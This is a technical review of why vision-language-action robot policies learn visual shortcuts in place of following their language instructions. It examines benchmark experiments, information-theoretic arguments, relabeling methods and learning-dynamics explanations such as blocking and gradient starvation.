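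Lian and colleagues ran this check three times with the same kind of VLA. The first run used 24 object-moving tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. The policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the normal policy in 47.8%. The gap was much larger on some individual tasks, so these similar averages aren't strong evidence that the instruction hardly mattered. The policy without instructions did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). With 50 trials per task, a 34-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

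For the second run they trained on all four LIBERO suites together:

| Suite | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The contrast between Object and Goal is expected from their entropies of 0 and 3.32 bits. A policy that chose one of the ten Goal tasks at random and completed it would score 10%. In Spatial, the instruction raised the score by almost eight points even though the layout already determines the task, perhaps because the words made the task easier to learn.

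The third run is less convincing. Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and reached an action loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses "comparable" and conclude that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data. But adding the instruction cut the loss by over a third. Its share of the avoidable loss is probably larger, because these policies learn to turn random noise into movements, and some of their loss can't be removed.

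Lian and colleagues then tested both policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the normal one succeeded in 55.2% of trials. They treat the first policy's failure as their key evidence for a shortcut. The failure shows that a policy relying on images alone does poorly in unfamiliar surroundings, but not that the normal policy was ignoring its instructions. The normal policy's higher success rate suggests that it had learned something from them.

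### A redundant instruction can still have an effect

From the inequality above, Lian and colleagues conclude that when H(L | S) is close to zero, a policy cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures. They add that standard imitation learning cannot fix this. That goes too far, because the inequality describes the training data. A swapped-instruction test pairs a scene with an instruction that never appeared with it in the data, and policies with the same training loss can behave differently on such pairs.

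The problem is visible in the formula that Lian and colleagues use for the policy:

π(a | s, l) = p(l | a, s) p(a | s) / p(l | s)

One argument uses Bayes' rule to write the policy as p(a | s, l) = p(l | a, s) p(a | s) / p(l | s), where a is the action, s is the scene and l is the instruction. When the scene determines the instruction, p(l | a, s) and p(l | s) cancel, leaving p(a | s), a policy that depends only on the scene. This holds for the combinations of scene and instruction in the data. For a swapped instruction, p(l | s) is zero, so the formula is undefined.

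In the Rescorla-Wagner example, the instruction had a strength of 0.96 because of its head start, even though it was completely redundant during joint training. A value of 0 bits therefore means that the data allow a policy to ignore the instruction but don't force it to.

A high average also doesn't guarantee that a policy follows the instruction in every scene. A policy can make no training errors by following the instruction in a ten-task scene, where it has to, and inferring the task from the scene alone in all the one-task scenes.

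### Datasets pooled from many laboratories

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million episodes. The collection lists 182,158 tasks, but only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most of the sub-datasets studied have fewer than ten tasks. A policy that recognizes the laboratory from the background can therefore rule out most tasks without the instruction.

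They asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three went for a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another laboratory's data. This is better evidence of a shortcut in varied data than Lian and colleagues' loss curves, because it shows what the policies did when the instruction asked for something else.

To see where such shortcuts come from, Xing and colleagues analyze two sub-datasets of equal size that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common. Within each sub-dataset, every viewpoint is equally useful for guessing the task, which is to say not at all. Across the pool, however, the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and this is worth exactly one bit of information about the task. Dividing that bit by the average entropy of tasks and viewpoints gives a score from 0 to 1:

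score = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each sub-dataset. The table lists the score for four cases and the uncertainty about the task that remains once the policy sees the viewpoint.

| Contents of each sub-dataset | C | Score | Uncertainty left for the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 1 task, 10 viewpoints | 6.6 | 0.38 | 0 bits |
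| 10 tasks, 1 viewpoint | 6.6 | 0.38 | 3.3 bits |
| 10 tasks, 10 viewpoints | 13.3 | 0.23 | 3.3 bits |

Adding nine viewpoints lowers the score as much as adding nine tasks does, but only the added tasks make the instruction necessary for identifying the task. With one task per sub-dataset, any of the ten viewpoints still identifies the task with certainty. A trainer who wants the policy to follow instructions should therefore check the last column rather than rely on the score.

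Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit for overlapping sub-datasets. It falls to zero when both contain all the same tasks and viewpoints, but only if they contain them in the same proportions. Suppose one laboratory uses task A in 90% of its episodes and viewpoint A in 90%, and another laboratory uses each of them in 10%. Every combination occurs in both, yet across the pool the viewpoint still predicts the task in 82% of episodes.

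### When more viewpoints help and when they hurt

Xing and colleagues tested their analysis on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They removed one of the two bowls, so that the robot only had to put the remaining one on a plate. Half of the training data paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions, and the other half paired a different range with different positions. They trained a purely visual policy, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, which already had extensive robot training. At test time, they paired each range of camera angles with the bowl positions from the other half.

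All three policies used the camera angle as a shortcut when each half of the data covered a narrow range of angles or when the two ranges were far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together made the policies rely on the shortcut less. This reliance ended before the policies began to succeed at the new combinations, so the early progress would not have been visible from the success rate alone. Adding more bowl positions and instructions helped the two policies that received language, but not the visual one.

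These tests measure how well a policy handles different camera angles more than whether it follows instructions. With only one bowl on the table, a policy could succeed by finding the bowl and ignoring the instruction.

Adding viewpoints can also make things worse. When Xing and colleagues went from two viewpoints to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero. With one viewpoint per task, the viewpoint fully identified the task. If each of the two original viewpoints had covered five tasks, seeing the viewpoint would have left log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the task.

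The distance between two laboratories' images also affects how quickly a learner comes to rely on them. Xing and colleagues consider a linear learner whose weights all start at zero, and show that the first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its input and the action. If the images from two laboratories become three times as far apart in the network's feature space, that update becomes about three times as large. The input is also about three times as large, so its contribution to the prediction grows about nine times as fast, just as salience grew with the square of the input in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

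In Open X-Embodiment, images from different laboratories differ greatly, while the instructions are similar because most involve picking up or opening something. This could explain why policies trained on it favor visual cues. However, the argument covers only the first step of a linear learner, and a pretrained network may already separate similar instructions well.

Xing and colleagues also ran a test in which the instruction did matter. In every demonstration, a real robot arm had a tissue bag and a snack bag in front of it. The left camera recorded the 20 demonstrations in which the tissue bag was the target, and the right camera recorded the 20 in which the snack bag was. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on these, then swapped the cameras and scored how often the policy reached for the object paired with the camera in training, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

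| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object removed the shortcut even though the new demonstrations never showed either bag from the other camera. Each camera now came with two instructions, so the camera alone no longer identified the task. The artificial images, made by a model that redraws a photograph from another angle, also helped. With ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance.

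In a related experiment, they cut objects out of some images and pasted them into others, so that a banana appeared in scenes that had contained only a watermelon, and vice versa. The shortcut score on the real robot fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. In simulation, where the score began at 1.0, the shortcut weakened but did not disappear.

### Collecting demonstrations that need an instruction

The simplest way to make the instruction add information is to record several tasks in the same scene, as Lian and colleagues recommend. This doesn't have to take more demonstrations. For example, a team recording 500 demonstrations might record 50 of a different task in each of ten scenes. The instruction would then add 0 bits of information about the task beyond what the scene shows. If all ten tasks are possible in every scene, the team could instead record five demonstrations of each task in each scene,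 and the instruction would add 3.32 bits. There would be fewer repetitions of each combination of task and scene, which could hurt if the movements need to be very precise.

The objects for every task should be on the table in every demonstration. Otherwise the policy can infer the task from which objects are there.

The order in which operators record tasks can also make the background predict the task. Xing and colleagues found this in a sub-dataset where people had changed the background over time while the operators moved from one task to the next. Shuffling the tasks during recording prevents this.

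When a team can't keep a visual cue constant, it can cross the cue with the instructions, so that each instruction occurs about equally often with each camera, background or table. The third object in the experiment with the two bags suggests that a partial crossing can be enough. It is still safer to cross the tasks that people will ask for, because the policy could learn to follow instructions only for the third object.

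### Relabeling old recordings

A team with a large existing dataset may not be able to record it again. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add instructions for things the robot could have done but didn't, which they call counterfactual labels. For a robot that drives around buildings and parks, the method works as follows:

1. A program cuts each recording wherever the robot changed direction, and labels each piece with a simple command based on the movement, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
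2. A small policy learns to carry out these simple commands.
3. At each cut, a vision-language model looks at the image and proposes another instruction that would have been possible there, along with the simple command that would begin it. If the robot turned right toward a hallway, the new instruction might be to go to the door on the left.
4. The small policy generates the movement for that command, and the program adds it to the dataset with the original image and the new instruction.

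The same image now comes with several instructions that require different movements. The small policy can produce different movements for the same image because its own commands come directly from the robot's movements, so they predict the movement well whatever the image shows.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower limit on the conditional mutual information. If M is the simple command, then

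I(L; A | S) ≥ H(M | S) − H(M | L, S)

The right side grows when each image comes with a wider variety of simple commands, and when each instruction makes clear which command is correct. Three equally common commands per image, each with unambiguous instructions, would guarantee at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Real labels fall short because some are wrong. Eleven people checked 440 labels and judged about 70% of the counterfactual labels correct, compared with about 60% of the labels that described what the robot actually did. A common fault in the counterfactual labels was a path that would probably have ended in a collision.

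A VLA trained with the noisy labels still beat an otherwise identical one by 27 percentage points on 27 navigation tasks in three real places, roughly doubling the success rate. The comparison policy had also trained on detailed descriptions written by a vision-language model, but these covered only what the robot had done, and the policy largely ignored its instructions. More detailed language therefore wasn't enough without examples of different movements for the same image.

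Glossop and colleagues got a similar result with a robot arm after generating 500,000 counterfactual instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings. With other objects on the table, the policy trained with these extra labels succeeded twice as often as one trained without them. The two did about equally well when the target was alone, as one would expect if the gain came from using the instruction and not from better motor skills.

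The method adds new actions but no new images. The policy learns how to start turning left, but the dataset has no image of what the robot would have seen after the turn. Glossop and colleagues suggest this is one reason their navigation policy often failed to return to its task after avoiding a person. The policy also ran slowly, which may have contributed.

### What a recent generalist policy does

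π0.7, a successor to π0.5 with about 5 billion parameters, trains on a much wider range of prompts. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, combine the overall task with an instruction for the current step, such as "open the fridge door". Some prompts also include an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, or notes on the speed and quality of the demonstration. According to Physical Intelligence, these prompts let the policy learn from many kinds of data, including recordings from different robots and videos of people.

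Instructions for single steps should add information, because the text changes several times while the room stays nearly the same. But a picture of the goal could easily make the text redundant. Ai and colleagues found that the policy learned much faster with goal pictures, because it only had to work out which movement leads from one image to the next. They included these pictures in only 25% of training examples and randomly left out other parts of the prompt. Their stated aim was to let the policy work with any combination of prompts, but leaving out the pictures also keeps the text necessary in most examples.

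π0.7 was tested on instructions that went against its training data. In the data, the robot always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub, and the test instruction was to do the opposite. Another test was to move food from a microwave to a fridge, after data had been collected only for the other direction. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. In the microwave task, however, it needed goal pictures that a separate image model generated from the instruction, so the words had an effect mainly through those pictures.

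Since π0.7 differs from its predecessors in many ways, these tests can't show which change was responsible. One experiment isolated task variety. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%. That supports collecting varied tasks, but Ai and colleagues measured success at new tasks, not how much the behavior changed when the instruction did.

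### How many conflicting examples are enough?

A dataset may contain only a few examples in which the instruction and the usual visual cue disagree. A simple linear learner shows how much this scarcity slows learning.

Let the scene cue s and the instruction cue l each be +1 for reaching left or −1 for reaching right. The correct action always follows the instruction, and the learner predicts it as wₛs + wₗl. When the cues agree, the prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, wₗ + wₛ. When they conflict, it depends only on the difference, wₗ − wₛ. If the cues agree in a fraction q of the examples, the average loss is

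½ [q(1 − (wₗ + wₛ))² + (1 − q)(1 − (wₗ − wₛ))²]

With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent closes a fraction 2ηq of the remaining gap in the sum and 2η(1 − q) of the remaining gap in the difference. Learning the difference, which separates the two cues, is therefore slower by a factor of q / (1 − q). The table shows how long it takes to close 90% of each gap, starting from weights of zero with η = 0.05.

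| Cues agree in | H(L \| S) | Slowdown | Steps to learn the sum | Steps to learn the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 4 | 28 | 114 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 19 | 23 | 460 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 99 | 22 | 2,300 |
| 100% | 0 bits | No limit | 22 | Never |

At 95% agreement, the learner masters the ordinary examples after a few dozen steps. Both weights are then close to 0.5, so the scene and the instruction nearly cancel when they conflict. Someone who stopped training at this point would still see good results on most of the data. If the policy already relied fully on the scene at the start, training would take about 600 steps instead of 460 to bring the difference between the weights equally close to its target.

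In every row with conflicting examples, the number of steps times the share of those examples is about 23. If each step processes one example on average, the learner needs about 23 conflicting examples, however many agreeing ones come in between. A trainer can therefore shorten training without new recordings by showing the existing conflicting examples more often. If they make up half of the training examples, the learner needs 45 steps.

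A real policy will need more than 23. This learner has only two inputs, and its instruction means the same thing in every scene, whereas a robot has to connect the words to objects in the image. A large network can also memorize a few conflicting demonstrations by recognizing details in their images, and still choose its actions from the scene alone everywhere else. Showing the same five demonstrations a hundred times makes this more likely, so the conflicting demonstrations should cover many scenes and tasks.

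## Predicting which of two sufficient cues a policy will learn

When the scene and the instruction are each enough to predict the action, which one a policy learns to use depends largely on how easy the visual cue is to pick up and on what the policy had learned before training on both cues began.

### Following instructions in one scene and ignoring them in another

Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 swapped instructions in LIBERO and also tested how much of the wording the policies needed. The table shows how often each policy completed the requested task in the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task.

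| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of the words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or blank | 10–13% | 7–12% |

Without a readable instruction, the policies fell back on a default task, such as turning on the stove. The default was occasionally the requested task, so the last row doesn't mean that the policies could use gibberish.

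On Object, where the layout predicts the task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0 to 1% of episodes with swapped instructions and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference. Each suite had its own policy in these tests, so Xie and Alanwar also tested a single policy trained on all four suites. It followed 98% of swapped instructions on Goal and 0% on Object. A high score in scenes that require the instruction is therefore weak evidence that the same network follows instructions elsewhere.

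π0.5 behaved differently on Object. It completed the requested task in 28% of swapped episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Unreadable instructions lowered its success at the usual tasks to between 62% and 72%, so it had not dropped the instruction altogether. The two policies differ in architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning, and the comparison can't separate these. But it does show that redundancy alone doesn't determine how much influence an instruction keeps.

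The ten tasks in Spatial share one goal, so a swapped-instruction test isn't possible there. When Xie and Alanwar made the instructions unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 61 to 64% of episodes. It succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed almost every time on others. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions that reached 90% on the same suite, so the layout would have been enough for most of the tasks that OpenVLA-OFT failed, but it had learned to depend on the instructions for them.

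### A colored square that the policy did not learn

Xie and Alanwar treat the pattern across the three suites as a correlation. To test the cause, they made the instruction redundant within the Goal suite. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on 428 demonstrations, with a square added to every frame of the main camera view whose color identified the task. They trained a control policy on the same demonstrations without the squares.

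Unlike the policy trained on Object, the policy trained with squares still followed most instructions, so redundancy alone is not enough to make a policy ignore them. After 15,005 training steps, the square had almost no influence on what the robot did. The policy followed 92% of the instructions that conflicted with the square, compared with 93% for the control policy. When the instructions were unreadable, it did the task the square indicated in 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for the control policy.

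This has the form of blocking, with the policy relying on the instruction rather than the square. OpenVLA's pretraining on robot episodes with instructions corresponds to the first stage, and fine-tuning with the square to the second. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the policy didn't learn the square because the pretrained instruction pathway already fit the data.

The match isn't exact, because the base model still had to learn the ten tasks during fine-tuning. The instruction had a head start but did not yet predict the movements. The explanation also has to account for Object, where an OpenVLA model with the same pretraining learned to ignore its instructions. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the vision encoder already represented the layout, which gave the scene the head start there. This is plausible, but it can explain either result afterwards unless someone measures both head starts before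 training.

The square may also have been hard to learn. It covered 1/64 of the main image and was missing from the second camera view, and random cropping cut off part of it in some frames. The researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They did not test whether the policy could learn the square when it had no other cue. A full blocking design would add three groups to the two they ran:

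| Group | First stage | Second stage | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction first (run) | Pretraining with instructions | Instruction and square | How much the policy learns about a redundant square |
| No square (run) | Pretraining with instructions | Instruction | How often the square's task happens anyway |
| Square only | Pretraining with instructions | Square, with blank instructions | Whether the policy can learn the square at all |
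| No history | Pretraining with instructions | Made-up code words and square | How much it learns when the words have no head start |
| Reverse order | Square, with blank instructions | Instruction and square | Whether the square can block the instruction |

The comparison could also be made within a single policy. Fixman and colleagues simulate a blocking design in which each learner gets a blocked cue and a control cue of the same salience. Similarly, a robot policy could be trained on five tasks with ordinary instructions and five with code words, with equally visible squares for all ten. If the policy used the squares only for the tasks with code words, its prior knowledge of ordinary language would be the likely reason.

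### Learning the scene first and the instruction second

Xie and Alanwar did not test the reverse order, the one that concerns a team adding instructions to a working visual policy. Two studies of other networks tested something similar, but neither involved language.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, then retrained them with a different goal. Suppose the first goal is a red cross and the second a red ring. Red already leads the agent to the reward, so the ring shape is redundant. Brown and Young then let the agents choose between pairs of objects in new mazes to find out which features they had learned to pursue. A new feature had much less influence on these choices when the second goal also contained a feature from the first. Every stage lasted 3 million steps, so the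 amount of training can't explain this difference. Reversing the two stages could also change the final preferences considerably, as one would expect from blocking.

A deep network can ignore a second input even when that input would help. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) fed the two halves of an image into separate pathways that joined later. They blurred one half at the start of training, then restored it and trained for another 180 epochs (passes through the data). If the blurring lasted long enough, the units in the last layer ended up responding only to the half that had always been sharp, and the network classified images less accurately than one trained on sharp halves throughout.

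A plain linear predictor does not have this problem. Kleinman and colleagues found that linear networks with several layers also recover eventually, but ordinary nonlinear networks may not. If robot policies behave the same way, a team that trains on images for a long time and adds informative instructions later may not get the full benefit of the new data. Both inputs in this experiment were images, however, and the network started without pretraining. The result is still a reason to introduce instructions early, and to test the policy if that is no longer possible.

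### Differences between policies trained on the same data

The choice of model can also greatly affect which cue a policy learns. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on two LIBERO Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. In crossed tests, they then paired each task with the other task's angle. An episode counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl position paired with that camera angle in training. The table gives averages over three training runs with the largest difference between angles.

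| Policy | Took the shortcut | Succeeded in crossed tests | Succeeded on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 62% |
| SmolVLA, action expert untrained at the start | 17% | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLA with an earlier backbone | 45% | 4% | 37% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 50% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but it completed only 10% of the crossed tasks. A low shortcut rate therefore doesn't mean a policy can carry out the instruction when the cues conflict.

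A second simulated test gives a clearer comparison because the instruction alone determined whether a cube should go left or right. In training, the background color also identified the correct side. In crossed tests, where the color indicated the wrong side, SmolVLA followed the background in 0% of episodes, although it succeeded in only 5%. The version whose action expert had no robot pretraining followed the background in 100% of episodes, as did π0, π0.5 and the version with the earlier backbone. Pretraining on robot actions thus seems to have kept SmolVLA from following the background, but it did not prevent this in π0, which also had extensive robot pretraining.

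Neither size nor general ability predicted which policies would resist the shortcut. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0. When Gerigk and colleagues put Qwen2.5-VL, the backbone with the best average benchmark scores, into the SmolVLA architecture, the policy had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. With PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, the architecture was even more susceptible. These results suggest that the backbone contributes to the problem, but the variants with new backbones probably also lacked SmolVLA's robot pretraining. The fairest comparison for them is the SmolVLA version whose action expert started untrained, but that version's shortcut rate varied widely between runs.

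The visual cue also affects whether a policy learns the shortcut. On a real robot, the researchers first paired each task with a cup color, then added a blue towel to the background of one task. With cup color alone, SmolVLA took the shortcut in 0% of crossed trials, and the version with the earlier backbone did so in 17.5%. Adding the towel raised these rates to 27.5% and 100%. Each rate comes from a single trained policy, but the increase for the version with the earlier backbone is too large to be explained by chance results in a few trials.

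### Measuring which cue controls the action inside a network

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a measurement that does not require running the robot. They recorded the network's internal state for the action tokens, just before it produces a movement, and averaged this state over the demonstrations of each task from its usual camera angle. That gave two reference points. They then kept an image from one task and gave the instruction for the other. The action margin compares how far the resulting state h is from each reference point:

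action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the average state for the instructed task, c_cue is the average state for the task paired with the camera angle, and the bars denote distance. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is negative when the state is closer to c_task and positive when it is closer to c_cue.

Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, ranking the policies by action margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Measuring the margin takes much less work than running hundreds of episodes because the only data required are first frames and swapped instructions. However, it requires a trained policy and a known pair of rival cues, and the 21 combinations came from only seven models.

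A second measure, the language share, separates the influence of the two inputs. Let S_L be how far the internal state moves along the line between the two reference points when only the instruction changes, and S_V how far it moves when only the camera angle changes. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

If changing the instruction moves the state by three units and changing the camera angle moves it by one, the instruction's share is 0.75. Robot pretraining raised this share at the start of fine-tuning for both SmolVLA and π0, so the share might measure the instruction's head start. During ordinary fine-tuning, the share rose too little or fell.

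The language share can be high even when the instruction does not control the robot. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to the image, the share rose above 90% in every model they evaluated, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes. They got better results with task scrubbing, a training method that makes the task harder to read from the visual features.

Attention knockout shows where the cues enter by stopping the action tokens from reading one input at one layer. If blocking the image lowers the action margin, the image was pushing the state toward the shortcut. In π0 and two versions of SmolVLA, this push came in the early layers. Language corrected it in SmolVLA's later layers, but the correction was weak or reversed in the policies that took shortcuts. A policy can therefore pick up the misleading visual cue and still do the right task if later layers give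 the instruction enough influence.

### Competition in deep networks

Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is an effect much like the competition in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With the usual classification loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. If the scene alone raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 99%, the probability of wrong answers falls from 50% to 1%, and the example then has a fiftieth of its earlier effect on the weights, including those that process the instruction.

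*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small network can learn one of two useful features and ignore the other. This happened when a slight shift in the data let a straight line separate the two classes. Longer training, a different optimizer and common methods for reducing overfitting did not change the result. More training on the same redundant data is therefore unlikely to make a policy use its instructions.

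Competition can become stronger when each input has its own layers before the two join. Consider a linear network in which each input passes through two weights, and call their product a. If the input has size x and the remaining error is e, then under gradient descent with matched starting weights,

da/dt = 2xae

The growth rate of a is proportional to a, so early advantages compound. If the scene signal is twice as large as the instruction signal, the scene's a grows a hundredfold in the time the instruction's a grows tenfold. The table shows how much each input contributes at the end of training when either would be enough. In the second row, the instruction's starting weight is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

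| Start | Shared first layer: scene / instruction | Separate first layers: scene / instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, very small weights | 0.79 / 0.21 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| Head start for the instruction | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.85 |

When the inputs share a first layer, the result is close to the four-to-one split in the earlier overshadowing example. When they have separate layers, the network relies almost entirely on the scene, but a modest head start for the instruction reverses this. More generally, the deeper the layer where inputs join in a linear network, the longer the network relies on only one of them. It may learn to use the other input later if that input adds information, but a network with more parameters than the data can determine may keep its bias permanently.

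VLAs fit this account only loosely. Image and instruction vectors enter the language model together, but the image has already passed through a deep vision encoder. Both pathways are also pretrained, so neither starts from tiny weights.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for a nonlinear network with separate encoders for two kinds of input. Each encoder starts with random weights, so some of its neurons happen to respond slightly to a useful feature. With the activation function used in the proof, doubling a neuron's response makes that response grow at least four times as fast. The encoder with the better random match therefore learns faster, and once it fits most of the data, the other has little left to learn.

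The cue a network learns can differ between classes. When Huang and colleagues trained a network to sort products by picture and description, the picture encoder learned nothing useful about some categories, and the text encoder failed on others. OpenVLA-OFT's results on Spatial would fit this pattern, since it could do some tasks without a readable instruction but not others. Random starting weights could also explain why two of the SmolVLA versions took the shortcut much more often in some training runs than in others. Trainers should therefore test several runs and look at each task separately.

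Xie and Alanwar cite this theory to explain why their policy did not learn the colored square. The theory applies less directly than they suggest, because Huang and colleagues assume no pretraining and that each input is insufficient for some examples. In the experiment with the square, pretraining was the proposed cause, and each cue was sufficient for every example.

*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) provides direct evidence of overshadowing between two inputs, color and depth images used to find defects. All three systems it examines learned too little from one input when trained on both, although training on that input alone worked well. The experiment with the colored square lacks this single-input comparison. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces such failures to neurons that mix features from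 both inputs where the inputs are combined, and to networks' tendency to find simple solutions.

A policy can also learn the less reliable cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how well it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). It shows, in theory and in experiments, that availability can outweigh predictivity. In the theoretical analysis, this bias appears in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but not in a linear one. Adding a few training examples in which the scene predicts the wrong action may therefore not be enough to make a policy rely on the instruction.

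Availability is hard to use for prediction. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured it in trained networks and found that it rose when a shortcut predicted the answer better, so availability and predictiveness aren't independent in practice. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned after another one. A team that removes the most obvious visual cue, such as the camera angle, should therefore check again for weaker ones, such as the background.

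### When text wins over the image

Many of the vision-language models on which robot policies are built favor text over images, so a policy that ignores its instructions is not evidence that networks generally favor images. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions about images and added a text that supported a different answer. They counted only the questions on which a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. The text preference ratio is the number of answers that followed the text divided by the number that followed either source.

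| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68% | 83% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |

These ratios are for false texts, and the prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. Telling Qwen2-VL to focus on the image instead of the text only lowered its preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%. The models date from 2024, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to current ones, but they show that a model's reliance on text depends on the task as well as the model.

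Deng and colleagues argue that the bias may come from training on far more pure text than text with images. This resembles a head start for language, since developers usually add vision to a model already trained on text. Vision-language models, like VLAs, typically receive many image tokens, yet they often follow the text over the image. This counts against the idea that a VLA ignores its instruction mainly because it receives more visual tokens than words.

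Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) found a similar imbalance in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, which tested whether models would report that two pieces of evidence contradicted each other. The models did so in about 90% of cases when both pieces were in the same modality, but in as few as 3% when the evidence was split between modalities. In the model the researchers examined, text contributed more than images to the output of the attention layers. Increasing attention to the weaker source improved detection, which suggests that this imbalance was part of the cause. More training on each modality separately did not solve the problem, but combining both within each training example helped.

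Xie and Alanwar found that neither input always determines the answer, even within the same model. They asked six vision-language models to locate a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that gave a range. As the picture became blurrier, the models relied on it less, but not by as much as they should have. In 39 to 78% of answers, they gave the midpoint of the range in the sentence. In another test, which showed familiar objects in unusual colors, such as a purple banana, the models named the color in the image 64 to 79% of the time, despite having learned the objects' usual colors from text.

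In these tests, text mostly serves as evidence, while an instruction specifies what to do. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two by giving models a picture and a text that supported different answers, along with an instruction to use one of them. Early layers gathered information from both sources at the words of the instruction, and later layers chose between them. Blocking 5% of the attention heads that the researchers had linked to this choice made the models much worse at following the instruction, but did not affect their general ability to process images and language. This resembles the late correction that Gerigk and colleagues found in SmolVLA. A vision-language model can therefore have a mechanism for choosing between sources based on an instruction, but fine-tuning on redundant instructions does little to train a policy to use it.

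### A ranking of the predictors

When both cues are sufficient, a trainer can use the following predictors, which start with the best supported:

1. Salience of the visual cue. The evidence is fairly strong, because researchers changed the camera angles or the background while keeping the policy and the tasks the same. More distinctive cues generally led to more shortcuts, both in simulation and on a real robot.
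2. A head start for the instruction. The evidence is moderate. Robot pretraining made a large difference to SmolVLA, and a head start could explain the unlearned square, but π0 took shortcuts despite its pretraining.
3. The model and training recipe. There is good evidence that these matter, but poor evidence about which model to choose. Size and benchmark scores did not identify the more robust policies.
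4. The order of training. Animals, maze agents and image networks all provide evidence that the earlier cue has an advantage. Applying this to a robot that learns the scene first and the instruction second is still an extrapolation.
5. The depth at which the inputs join. The effect follows mathematically for linear networks, but its size in a pretrained VLA is unknown.
6. The number of tokens for each input. This is the weakest predictor, since it rests on a count and text often wins in vision-language models despite having fewer tokens.

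## Training the policy to use the instruction when the scene would do

A team that can't collect better data can still change how the policy learns from the data it has. The training loss alone doesn't favor using a redundant instruction, so the team has to add something that does. It can reward actions that depend on the instruction, make the visual cue harder to use, train on instructions before images, or hide some of the inputs.

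### LangForce

Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to reward actions that depend on the instruction. Its objective is a log-likelihood ratio,

log [π(a | s, l) / p(a | s)] = log p(l | a, s) − log p(l | s)

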